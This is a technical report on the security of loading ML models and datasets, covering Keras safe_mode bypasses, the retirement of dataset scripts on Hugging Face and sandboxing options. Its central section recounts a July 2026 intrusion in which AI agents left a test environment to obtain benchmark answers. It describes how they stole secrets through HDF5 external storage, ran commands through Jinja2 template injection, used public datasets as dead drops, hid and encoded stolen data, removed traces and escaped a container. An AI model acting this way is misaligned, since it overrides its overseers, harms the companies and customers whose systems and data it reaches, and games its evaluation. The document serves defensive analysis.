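The Keras library has a setting called `safe_mode`, which is on by default. Keras models can include Lambda layers, which contain small pieces of Python code, and safe mode is supposed to block the unsafe ones. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found three ways around it:

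- **CVE-2025-1550:** The configuration file could name any Python function as a layer, and Keras would call it while loading the model. Keras 3.9 limited imports to approved modules, mostly its own.
- **CVE-2025-9906:** A file could still call functions inside Keras, including one that turned safe mode off. It could then load a second model with no restrictions. The developers responded by accepting only classes designed for saved models and by blocking several internal functions.
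- **CVE-2025-9905:** Keras ignored the setting for models in its older HDF5 format, without telling the user. Version 3.11.3 applied the same restrictions to both formats.

Asking the user to approve each item did not work reliably either. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, lists the unfamiliar types in a file for the user to allow or reject. Digregorio and colleagues made files in which the name Skops checked differed from the function it called. Until Skops 0.12.0 fixed this, a user could approve what looked like a whole-number type and so let the file run commands.

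### Removing dataset scripts altogether

Hugging Face took a more drastic approach with `datasets`, its library for loading data. Many older datasets came with a Python loading script. The release notes for *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0* announced that users would soon have to set `trust_remote_code=True` to run one. The same release switched the library to the Hub's Parquet copy of a dataset where possible, so most old datasets could load without their scripts. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that version 4.0.0, released in July 2025, removed support for the scripts and the setting that allowed them.

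Removing support for dataset scripts left no check for an attacker to bypass, but it also broke many working programs. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user could no longer load a standard dataset for recognising names in text. Another user got the same error while following Hugging Face's own tutorial. When BIGPATENT, a collection of patents, stopped loading, a contributor proposed an update to its repository, and other datasets that had depended on scripts needed similar repairs.

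Users also lost a convenient way to share their processing steps. A script could read an unusual raw format and clean the data each time someone loaded it. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user who had processed a database this way asked what to do instead. Users can still run their own code locally to build a dataset, but they have to publish the result instead of the script.

As another workaround, both forum threads suggest installing an older version of the library, which brings back the scripts and their risks. Removing the scripts protects only programs that use the new version, and a loader that ran remote code was still one of the ways into Hugging Face's workers in July 2026.

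This would be harder to do for models. A dataset script usually produces a table, so somebody can run it once in a safe place and publish the table, but the code for a new architecture has to run every time someone uses the model. Hugging Face's developers could review that code and add it to Transformers, and Siddiq and colleagues found many users asking for this. But review needs people to do it, and Hugging Face had 36,697 repositories with custom code in the study, while OpenMMLab, where maintainers review every contribution, had 16 repositories.

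### Can a consent switch be a security boundary?

A security boundary is a limit that developers intend to hold against a deliberate attacker. If someone gets past it, the developers treat this as a vulnerability and fix it. Hugging Face has handled `trust_remote_code` this way, fixing the kernel and Diffusers flaws.

After the second bypass, Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", and it declined to act on the HDF5 flaw. It argued that a truly safe mode is not really possible in Python and that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. But it added that the Keras developers might disagree, and they did fix the flaw.

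There is a good case for keeping such settings. With `trust_remote_code` off, an attacker can't succeed just by putting a hostile Python file in a repository. They also need a flaw in the library, which the developers can fix once they know about it. When Diffusers moved to a single check, it closed several ways around the setting at once, including some that nobody had reported separately and perhaps nobody had noticed.

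Google's argument is stronger for a service that constantly opens strangers' files. The process that enforces the setting is the one the attacker wants to control, so one unchecked way to load code gives the attacker everything that process can reach. Developers also keep adding features, and each new way to load code needs the check. Transformers had offered `trust_remote_code` for years before the kernel loader bypassed it.

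The names of these settings can also make people too confident. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked how comfortable they would be running various pieces of code. Average comfort with a Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's `weights_only` raised average comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small and not representative.

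Consent means even less when users do not know what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of these settings and found developers who thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library load descriptive information. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model. Many turned the setting on simply to get a model to load.

An attacker can request a job on a conversion service, so asking the requester for consent to run a model's code offers no protection, and the operator has to decide for everyone. Leaving the setting off and rejecting models that need custom code will stop the simplest attacks but also turn away some legitimate models. Pluto Security advises operators to assume that the setting may fail and load models in isolated containers with no production credentials or outgoing network access.

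## How did a dataset break into Hugging Face's conversion workers in July 2026?

On 11 July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading datasets for its workers to process. The agents ran on OpenAI models that had left a test environment and were looking for the answers to a benchmark, a set of problems for measuring a model's ability. They first read a worker's secrets, and within twelve hours they were running commands.

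Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, and OpenAI described the same events in a technical report. Hugging Face's investigators used the platform's logs and the agents' own logs, which they recovered from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. The two reports agree on how the agents got in, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because the companies worked together. Hugging Face describes a single agent, whereas OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, which shared methods and stolen credentials on an improvised message board.

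### Getting a worker to open the file

Hugging Face's workers open each public dataset to make its preview and Parquet copy, so the agents did not have to persuade anyone to download anything. The uploader chooses the file and its contents. The Hub holds hundreds of thousands of datasets, according to DuckDB (2026), a database project whose software can query them directly.

Uploading requires an account. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset on the Hub, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the tokens for the other agents. A newly registered account could have published the same files, so keeping those tokens secret would not have prevented this kind of attack.

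The workers had one relevant defence, a list of web addresses from which they could fetch data. The security company SecureLayer7 describes an earlier attempt to make a worker contact the cloud metadata service, which provides the node's credentials, but this filter blocked the request. The agents then switched to methods that made no web requests for the filter to check.

### Reading a worker's secrets through HDF5

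HDF5 is a format for large scientific datasets. A file can contain many arrays, each with a header that describes its size and number type. The numbers are usually in the same file, but with a feature called external raw storage, the header lists one or more other files and the position and number of bytes to read from each. The HDF5 library opens those files and returns the array as if its numbers had been in the original file.

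This is useful when a laboratory instrument has already written a huge file of raw measurements. A researcher can describe the measurements in a small HDF5 file without copying them.

The library cannot check whether the other file contains measurements, because any file is a series of bytes that can be read as an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a file contains the text `KEY=abc`, for example, the array is 75, 69, 89, 61, 97, 98, 99. These are the standard codes for the seven characters, and anyone who sees them can turn them back into text.

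The agents' HDF5 file gave the path of a special file in which Linux shows a process its own environment variables. Hugging Face had put secrets in these variables. The attack went as follows:

1. An agent uploaded a dataset that contained the HDF5 file.
2. A worker opened the file to fetch the first rows for the preview.
3. The HDF5 library followed the path in the header and read the worker's environment variables.
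4. The worker returned them as rows of the dataset, through the same web interface that supplies every other preview.

SecureLayer7 lists the names the agents gave to the parts of the dataset. The name of the part that returned the environment ended in "u8", a common abbreviation for an unsigned 8-bit integer (a whole number from 0 to 255). Two other parts whose names ended in "u8" returned the worker's source code. The source code was probably less valuable to the agents than the secrets, because Hugging Face develops much of this software in public.

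According to OpenAI, an agent uploaded the file at 04:35 UTC, and a worker returned its secrets three minutes later. By 05:04 the credentials were on the message board.

No foreign code ran, and the HDF5 library behaved as documented, so a scanner looking for dangerous functions would have found none. The address filter did not apply either, because the worker had fetched an ordinary file from the Hub, as it had to for every dataset, and the path inside that file led to the worker's own disk. A program can apply a rule to such a path only after parsing the HDF5 header.

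The worker was acting as a confused deputy, because it published files that the agents had no permission to read.

Agents in other test runs repeated the method. One of them retrieved a worker's environment data through an outside service that takes screenshots of web pages. It had the service load a page that requested the data from Hugging Face, then recovered cloud-storage credentials from the screenshot.

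Later that day an agent found a second flaw involving HDF5, this time a memory error. A crafted file made a worker read past the end of a block of memory and return some of the adjacent data. OpenAI says the amount of data returned was limited but does not say whether any of it was useful. The agents' main method of running commands did not depend on this flaw.

#### Earlier warnings from other formats

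The path flaws in ONNX had already shown the same danger, so a service that accepted both formats would have had good reason to check HDF5 too. ONNX's developers could treat a path that leaves the model's folder as a flaw and fix it, because such a path breaks the format's rules. The behaviour was harder to recognise as a bug in HDF5, because reading another file is a documented feature that researchers use on their own data. It becomes dangerous when a service with access to secrets opens a stranger's file and then shows the stranger the result.

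### Running commands through a template

The HDF5 method let the agents copy files but not run code. To run code, they used fsspec, a Python library that lets a program open files from many kinds of storage with the same commands. The beginning of an address, such as `https://` for a website or `s3://` for Amazon's storage service, determines which part of fsspec handles it.

One of these handlers, called `reference`, presents pieces of existing files as if they were separate files. For example, a climate researcher might publish a short description of which bytes in a large archive belong to which month, so that colleagues can read one month without downloading the rest. For each piece, it lists the archive's address, the starting offset and the length.

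An archive may contain thousands of pieces at regular intervals. The format allows a formula in place of a number so that the author doesn't have to list them all. The formulas use Jinja2, a template engine that many Python programs use to produce web pages. A template is text with expressions marked by double braces, and the engine replaces each expression with its result. If every piece is 1,000 bytes long and `i` counts the pieces, the author can write `{{ i * 1000 }}` as the offset, and Jinja2 will produce 0, 1000, 2000 and so on.

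According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents replaced the offset with an expression that ran a command. fsspec evaluates such an expression before converting the result to a number, so the command ran even if the conversion then failed. Malicious code in a broken pickle file likewise runs before the file fails to load.

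This kind of attack is called template injection. It often happens when a website inserts a visitor's text into a template before evaluating it, so that text meant for display becomes part of a program. In this case, fsspec handled the whole description as if its user had written it. That is reasonable when a researcher is reading a colleague's archive, but the worker passed fsspec a description written by a stranger.

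#### From a formula to Python's own functions

Jinja2's expressions can be dangerous because they work on real Python objects, which have many links to one another. The expressions look limited, but besides doing arithmetic and repeating a piece of text, they can follow these links by looking up a value's properties with a dot.

A function written in Python has a link to the global names of the module that defines it. Those names lead to Python's built-in functions, one of which runs any text as code. An expression can therefore start from a harmless helper object that Jinja2 supplies to every template and follow a few links to that built-in function, without importing anything. Some home-made pickle loaders had a similar weakness.

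The security company Hacktron found that the `reference` handler used the ordinary version of Jinja2, not the sandboxed version, which a programmer has to choose deliberately. The sandbox checks each property before returning it and blocks names that begin with an underscore, which Python uses for an object's internal links. The route to the built-in functions depends on such names, so the sandbox would have raised an error, but a formula such as `i * 1000` would still have worked.

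Jinja2's sandbox would not have been a complete solution. Its developers have patched it several times after researchers found ways to escape it, some through Python's string-formatting functions. An offset needs only whole numbers, addition and multiplication, so a small parser that accepted nothing else would give an attacker far less to work with.

#### A check after the damage

Hugging Face's software checked that a dataset's files belonged to the dataset's repository, but Hacktron's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* explains that this check came too late. The worker first set up the fsspec handler that the uploader had chosen, then checked where the resulting path led. Setting up the `reference` handler involved evaluating the formulas in the description, so the agents' command could run before the worker could reject the path.

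The address itself could also contain the whole description. An address that starts with `data:` includes its own content, so the worker could read the description without contacting another website, and the filter again had no outside site to block.

Hacktron worked this out from the patches Hugging Face published. OpenAI's report confirms that the attack used the `reference` handler and an unsandboxed Jinja2 expression, but it does not discuss the order of the checks. Hacktron's explanation of the order fits the patches well and is probably right.

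OpenAI's list of key events gives the times on 11 July:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:12 | An agent makes an HDF5 file that points to a worker's environment variables |
| 04:35 | The file reaches the Hub |
| 04:38 | A worker opens the file and returns its secrets |
| 05:04 | The credentials appear on the agents' message board |
| 15:04 | An agent confirms the second HDF5 flaw, which exposes nearby memory |
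| 15:31 | An agent prepares the template attack |
| 16:07 | A worker runs an agent's command for the first time |
| 17:58 | Agents collect cloud credentials from several workers |

An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that the template could run one. The first real command followed soon after, so anyone watching for failed or cautious attempts would have had little time to respond.

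### Results through ordinary dataset pages

The agents used the Hugging Face Hub to send commands to the compromised workers and collect the results, so they never had to connect to a worker directly. They put a small Python program on the workers that checked a public dataset on the Hub every five seconds for a file of new commands. The program ran the commands and uploaded the output to the same dataset, with separate files for each worker.

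When the program started on a new worker, it also uploaded a report that included details of the machine's processes and network, temporary credentials for the node, and some results from the dataset service's database.

This traffic would have been hard to separate from normal work by its destination alone, because a dataset worker has to download files from the Hub and publish converted ones there, much as the agents' program did. ZenML adds that the agents compressed and encoded their commands and stolen data, so a simple search of the logs would not have found readable passwords. After Hugging Face worked out the encoding, it recovered about four times as many stolen secrets as it had first found.

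Using public datasets also exposed the stolen material to anyone who found the repositories while they were public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a monitoring system found two repositories the agents had used this way and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it catalogued, including the agents' tools, command output and largely intact stolen files. The uploads spanned about eight and a half hours, from the evening of 11 July into the next morning.

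### The number of workers and actions

The agents ran code on 41 production dataset workers, by OpenAI's count. They repeated the template attack on more workers the next day, and once one agent had made it work, others could copy it. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less prominent of the two models in the incident, used the attack to run code on a worker and obtain temporary credentials for the worker's node. From the workers, the agents gained administrative access to several clusters in under 13 hours.

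Hugging Face's investigators recovered a much larger number of individual actions. The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives a total of 17,613 between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
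| 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering the clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and removing traces |

The total includes 4,914 actions from the two days before any worker opened the first HDF5 file, although it is sometimes quoted as the size of the attack on Hugging Face. It covers only the actions investigators could recover, so the agents may have done more.

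Most of the agents' actions failed, according to ZenML. The agents tried thousands of unsuccessful paths, switching to others when one closed. A human intruder might have given up or been noticed after far fewer failures, but a low success rate is not much of an obstacle for software that can easily keep trying. Only a few flaws mattered, and a defender could have blocked the whole campaign at the loader by fixing two of them.

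### Customer data and stolen credentials

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed the content of only five customer datasets. According to its summary, reproduced by Schneier on Security, the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two collections of security problems. The agents were trying to get the answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. They also read some operational records about customers' search queries to the dataset service.

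According to OpenAI's more detailed account, one agent downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI says another agent took a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, while others read ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset and a small number of rows from a private dataset. OpenAI does not match these items to Hugging Face's five datasets, so it is unclear whether the two lists cover exactly the same material.

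Hugging Face itself lost more than its customers did. The agents downloaded four of its private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code-hosting service and staff messaging system. They had been looking for a few benchmark answers, and they reached all of this through the dataset workers.

Hugging Face found no sign that the attackers had altered public models, datasets or Spaces applications. It also checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean.

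The agents changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and opened a draft pull request, which triggered an automated test run and sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that, in general, an intruder may have had the access to alter a package even if the package is clean, and data may have left a system even if the logs show no bulk theft.

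### Hugging Face's corrected account

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. The notice described "two code-execution paths" in the dataset service: a loader that ran remote code and the template injection. Readers would naturally take the first path to mean a dataset script.

The later timeline corrected this. Only the template injection ran code. The other way in, the HDF5 file, returned the contents of local files. OpenAI's report says the first agent to use the HDF5 method ran no operating-system commands. The security company Elastic describes the new timeline as a clarification, but the change matters for protecting similar services, because an operator who relied on the first notice might have concluded that banning dataset scripts would stop half of the attack.

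The dataset viewer had stopped supporting scripts by November 2023, according to a note a Hugging Face developer wrote that month. The agents got in more than two and a half years later, through a data format and a description of where to find data.

The mistake is understandable because the notice was written during the investigation, before Hugging Face had finished assessing whether customers' data was affected or knew which company's models were behind the attack. Accounts that still list remote code as one of the two ways in are probably repeating that notice.

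### Repairs to the loader

Hugging Face changed the dataset service to accept only the five fsspec handlers it needs for its normal work. Hacktron points out that this excludes `reference` and `data`. A worker now refuses an address that needs either handler, without first reading any description or evaluating a formula. ZenML reports that Hugging Face also stopped this part of the service from evaluating template expressions, and Hacktron found new tests to catch the problem if a later change brings it back.

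Allowing only a short list of handlers is a stronger fix than moving the path check would have been, because fsspec supports dozens of storage types. Another handler, perhaps one added later, might also run code while the worker sets it up.

This change may also prevent some legitimate datasets from getting a preview. A researcher who uses a `reference` description to share part of a climate archive will have to publish the data in another form to get a preview on Hugging Face. Other people can still read the original description with fsspec on their own machines, but they have to decide whether to trust its author.

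The fix Hacktron describes applies to Hugging Face's software, not to fsspec, so any other company that passes strangers' descriptions to the `reference` handler has to add its own check.

Limiting fsspec's handlers would not stop the HDF5 attack, because the HDF5 library opens the outside file itself. Hacktron's account of the patches does not cover this flaw. The most direct fix is for the worker to check each array's header and reject the file if any array uses external raw storage. This takes little computation, because the header shows whether an array uses external storage and the worker does not need to read the array's numbers.

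Rejecting HDF5 files that use external storage would inconvenience very few uploaders. A file path from the creator's computer usually doesn't exist on Hugging Face's machines, so a legitimate dataset with external storage would probably have failed to load anyway. The creator can copy the external data into the HDF5 file before uploading it.

HDF5 has other features that refer to outside files, including links to objects in a second HDF5 file and virtual arrays assembled from several files. These are less useful for stealing passwords because the other file normally must also be HDF5. They could still expose any private scientific data on the machine. A service that previews strangers' datasets has little reason to follow these references.

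## How are workers isolated, and what does each kind of isolation stop?

Hugging Face's repairs closed the routes the agents had used into its dataset workers. Other formats and libraries probably have undiscovered flaws, so an operator also has to plan for a file that takes control of a worker. Isolation limits what the attacker can do next. Kinds of isolation differ mainly in which software the attacker has to break to get out.

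### The rule of 2

The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, use *The Rule Of 2* to decide when a parser needs a sandbox. Under this rule, code may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, a language without memory safety (such as C or C++), and high privilege. Chrome's security team will generally not approve a feature that has all three.

The safetensors converter that HiddenLayer examined combined untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege. It took files from strangers, used PyTorch, much of which is C++, and had a bot token that worked across the whole site. A conversion service has to accept untrusted input. For a few formats it can avoid unsafe languages, as the Rust reader for safetensors does. Choosing a Python library is often not enough, because Chromium counts a safe-language wrapper around C++ code as unsafe, and the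 usual Python packages for PyTorch and HDF5 are wrappers around C or C++. For most workers, the remaining option is to reduce privilege.

The rule targets memory errors, so it would let the pure-Python pickle loader open an untrusted file with high privilege. An operator therefore needs a stricter rule that also treats a reader as unsafe if a file can make it call functions or evaluate templates.

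Chromium also recommends normalization, in which a process with few privileges converts a complicated file to a much simpler format, and a more privileged process reads only the simple version. For example, a sandboxed process can turn a PNG image into a plain block of pixels.

Conversion to safetensors is well suited to being split between two processes. The first runs in a sandbox without credentials, where it opens the pickle file and writes the safetensors file. The second holds the publishing token and checks the result with a strict reader before publishing it. A hostile pickle file could still take over the first process and choose the numbers in the output, but it could not get the publishing token from that process.

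### A separate process and user

The simplest isolation is to run the loader as its own process, under a user account that owns nothing important. The operating system then stops it from reading other users' private files or the memory of their processes. A new process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, so the operator has to clear them. If Hugging Face had opened HDF5 files in a process with a cleared environment, a file that pointed to the process's own environment variables would have exposed none.

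An attacker who runs code in this process can still read any file readable by all users, and can usually use the network. To gain more access, they need a bug in a program with more privileges, and the most exposed one is the kernel. Programs use system calls to make the kernel open files, start other programs and do other tasks. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and each runs kernel code that may contain a bug.

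Starting a process takes little time. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining processes without administrator rights, sets a target of under 10 milliseconds. The overhead grows if a program needs a great many processes. Chromium's developers have considered splitting the browser's network code into a separate process for each website, but warn that this would "explode the number of processes".

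### System-call filters

Seccomp is a Linux feature that lets a process give up system calls it does not need. Before opening the untrusted file, the loader installs a filter, a short program that the kernel runs at every later system call. The filter checks the call's number and arguments, then allows the call, refuses it or ends the process. Neither the loader nor an attacker who takes it over can remove the filter afterwards.

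A strict seccomp filter could have stopped the HDF5 attack. The worker would open the uploaded file and then block itself from opening any others, so the kernel would reject the HDF5 library's attempt to open the path in the file's header. Seccomp cannot allow some paths and block others, because the filter receives only the memory address of the path, not its text. Landlock, a separate Linux feature, can restrict a process's file access to particular folders.

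An attacker inside a system-call filter needs a kernel bug that the allowed calls can reach, so allowing fewer calls is safer, but a filter that is too strict breaks the program. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224. Python makes a strict filter harder to use because it often reads parts of a library from disk only when a program first uses them. A loader that can no longer open files may fail halfway through a job unless its developer has imported everything in advance.

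Filters meant for every kind of program are loose for this reason. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that the default filter in Docker, a container program, allows 361 system calls unconditionally.

The kernel runs the filter at each system call, so the filter slows programs most when they make many small requests. A converter that reads weights in large blocks makes relatively few.

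### Containers

Linux uses namespaces to give a container a separate view of the machine, and control groups to limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Most container software adds a seccomp filter, which Agache and colleagues consider the container's most important security boundary.

To escape a container, an attacker needs either a kernel bug that the filter does not block or a mistake in how the operator set up the container. Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug can reach every container on the machine.

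Agents used both routes in July 2026. At Hugging Face, an agent used Kubernetes credentials from a compromised worker to enter a container that already had extensive rights over its node, which let it take control of the node. On 19 July, in OpenAI's research environment, agents noticed that their container's host ran a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They adapted a public exploit, escaped the container and gained root (full administrative) access to the node.

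Containers add little to a program's running time because its code runs directly on the processor and calls the host's kernel. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that creating and removing a Docker container took 1.014 seconds. Docker itself accounts for most of a container's start time, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, so an operator can save some of that time by replacing Docker with simpler software.

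### A kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process. It handles the container's system calls itself, and asks a helper process, the Gofer, to open any files that are outside the sandbox. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language.

To escape gVisor, an attacker first has to find a bug in the Sentry. That gives them control only of a process with a strict seccomp filter, so they also need a bug in the host's kernel. When Young and colleagues studied gVisor, the Sentry offered programs 211 system calls but used only 55 of the host's. Its filter blocked the rest, including the ordinary calls for opening files and network connections, which attackers often exploit. The filter that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined in 2026 allowed 84 host system calls.

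Calculations run at full speed under gVisor because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. System calls, file access and network traffic are slower. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, data pipelines that mostly calculate should see little or no slowdown, but programs that mostly read and write should perform worse. A conversion worker does little calculation for the amount of data it moves, so it may slow down more than a typical pipeline.

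Young and colleagues found in 2019 that opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container, and importing a Python library usually took two to four times as long. Keeping the libraries in the Sentry's in-memory file system cut the import time by 40% to 70%. The time to create and remove a container rose only slightly, to 1.117 seconds.

These figures are now useful mainly for identifying which operations are slowed. In 2023, gVisor gained a faster way to intercept system calls on most Linux machines (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*). *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a gVisor deployment in healthcare, reports a slowdown of about 20% to 40% for sequential file reads and an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. The slower reads would noticeably affect a service that converts very large models, but it could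 still finish most jobs in a reasonable time.

### Micro virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and processor features keep it separate from the host. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides its virtual disk and network card. Conventional monitors support dozens of devices, and their virtual machines can take seconds to start. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, leaves out nearly all of these devices.

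Amazon built the microVM software Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust, 96% fewer than QEMU, a widely used conventional virtual machine monitor. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine and lets operators keep their existing container tools.

An attacker who controls the loader can attack the kernel inside the microVM, but success there gains them only that microVM. They still have to find a flaw in one of two places:

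- **The monitor:** Firecracker runs in a restricted process of its own, with a filter that allowed 24 system calls in the 2020 version. An attacker who takes it over needs a further flaw to control the host.
- **KVM:** This is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and it had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020. A serious flaw in KVM could give the attacker the host directly.

An attacker may also be able to learn secrets without escaping the isolated worker, by measuring how other programs affect shared parts of the processor, such as its caches. Amazon turns off some processor features on its Lambda machines to reduce this risk.

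Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM starts in less than 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 MB of memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. One host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. The short start-up time depends on a stripped-down kernel, since the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer.

In tests, a Firecracker microVM performed only about 13,000 small disk reads a second because it handled them one at a time, while the host's disks could perform more than 340,000. Larger reads could take more than twice as long as on the host. Amazon's engineers expected to improve this, so an operator should measure disk speed on a current version with real model files.

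The day after the escape on 19 July, OpenAI required all workloads in its research container service to run in microVMs. Its longer-term plan requires virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted code from its models.

#### A comparison of five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products for running AI-written code on the same computer. They counted the distinct system calls that each product's isolation software made to the host while a program inside imported two common Python libraries. They also checked 28 places where details of the host might leak into the sandbox.

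| Product | Isolation | Different host system calls | System calls its filter allows | Leaks found in 28 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 10 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Filter present, number not measured | 1 |

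Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default filter, so its missing filter is not typical of containers. The leaks are more typical, because most of them result from sharing a kernel with the host. For example, code in the container could see the host's exact kernel version, which an attacker can use to choose which published flaws to try.

The microVM products also differed. Arrakis let ordinary programs inside the microVM use the processor's virtualization features, which gives an attacker more code to probe. E2B's self-hosted version used a default copy of Firecracker that its developers had not updated for 399 days. Even a strong design offers little protection against flaws made public during that time.

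### Parsers compiled to WebAssembly

WebAssembly, an instruction format that web browsers run, can isolate a single library within a process. Developers can compile C and C++ code to this format. The compiled library gets its own block of memory and cannot address anything outside it. It also cannot make system calls, and the only outside functions it can call are those the surrounding program provides.

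RLBox is a toolkit for using libraries in this way, and Mozilla uses it in Firefox for several libraries that parse fonts, text and other content from websites. RLBox marks every value that comes back from the isolated library as untrusted, and the programmer has to check the value before the rest of the program can use it.

Suppose a service compiled the GGUF reader from llama.cpp to WebAssembly. A file that triggered one of the reader's overflows could still corrupt the reader's own memory and make it return false results. To take over the worker, the attacker would also need a mistake in the program's checks on those results, or a bug in the WebAssembly compiler or runtime.

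Running a library inside WebAssembly avoids starting a process for each file, but the library's code usually runs somewhat slower than a normal build, and each library takes programming work to adapt. Ordinary WebAssembly is limited to 4 GB of memory, so a program reading a large model would have to process it in pieces. The technique suits small parsers much better than it suits PyTorch, which has a huge amount of code and uses GPUs.

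The functions that the surrounding program gives to WebAssembly code matter as much as the memory limit. If a service had compiled the HDF5 library to WebAssembly but given it a function that could open any file, the July 2026 attack would still have worked.

### GPUs

Most training and much inference need GPUs, processors that perform many calculations at once. A program controls a GPU through a driver, much of which runs in the host's kernel. The driver accepts complicated requests that contain sizes, memory addresses and commands. Any container with access to the GPU can send these requests, so a bug in the driver may give that container control of the host.

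Container software also has to connect each container to the GPU at startup. On machines with NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this, with high privileges on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a hostile container take full control of its host. A privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container's image, one of which could make the helper run code from the image. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* lists the severity as 9.0 out of 10.

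The flaw affected versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before. The danger was greatest for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, because one customer could have reached the models and data of all the others. Wiz recommended that operators supplement containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization.

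A hostile model file alone could not have exploited this flaw, because the attacker had to control the container image. A conversion service that builds its own images was therefore less exposed than a service that hosts customers' applications. But if an attacker could change images in a shared registry, as Wiz could at Hugging Face in 2024, both would face much the same risk.

#### Giving a sandbox access to a GPU

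gVisor can give a container access to an NVIDIA GPU by passing the container's requests on to the driver in the host's kernel. It forwards only the kinds of request it recognises, which leaves the attacker with fewer to try. If one of those triggers a bug in the driver, however, the attacker may gain control of the host without having to break the Sentry first.

With passthrough, a virtual machine gets a whole GPU to itself instead. The virtual machine runs its own copy of the driver, and hardware on the host restricts which memory the GPU can reach. Exploiting a driver bug therefore normally gets an attacker no further than the virtual machine they already control. Passthrough is expensive because one job occupies a whole GPU, but some data-centre GPUs can be divided into hardware partitions for different virtual machines. Whichever arrangement operators use, they also have to clear the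 GPU's memory between customers.

Firecracker's developers removed the GPU driver from the code they started with, and the 2020 version did not support passthrough. Agache and colleagues thought the hardware of the time could not support passthrough for thousands of short-lived virtual machines. An operator who wants to use a GPU inside a virtual machine generally needs a virtual machine monitor with more features, and therefore more code to attack.

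A conversion service can usually keep untrusted files off its GPU machines, because copying weights from one format to another does not require a GPU. The service can open the file in a microVM that has only CPUs, and send only the safetensors result to machines with GPUs. This does not work for a model with remote code, because its author's Python files have to run wherever the model runs. Such a model is safest on a GPU that no other customer is using.

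### One sandbox per job

Operators must also decide how long each worker runs. A long-running worker loads its libraries once and processes thousands of files. If a malicious file takes control of the worker, the attacker can read or change every job it handles afterward. HiddenLayer demonstrated this on its imitation of the conversion service, where a replaced function stayed in place for later requests. The agents' control program at Hugging Face also relied on workers that kept running.

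When each job gets a new sandbox, the operator destroys it once the job ends or reaches a time limit. This removes any program the attacker has left there, as well as cached files that could affect somebody else's job, such as the remote code that Transformers saved before asking for permission. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, gives as one reason for using Firecracker that it offered the strongest isolation that still started fast enough for every job to have its own virtual machine.

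#### The cost for a million files a day

A service that converts a million files a day averages 11.6 files a second. Firecracker can start up to 150 microVMs a second, so starting the virtual machines is not the main difficulty, and loading Python libraries takes longer.

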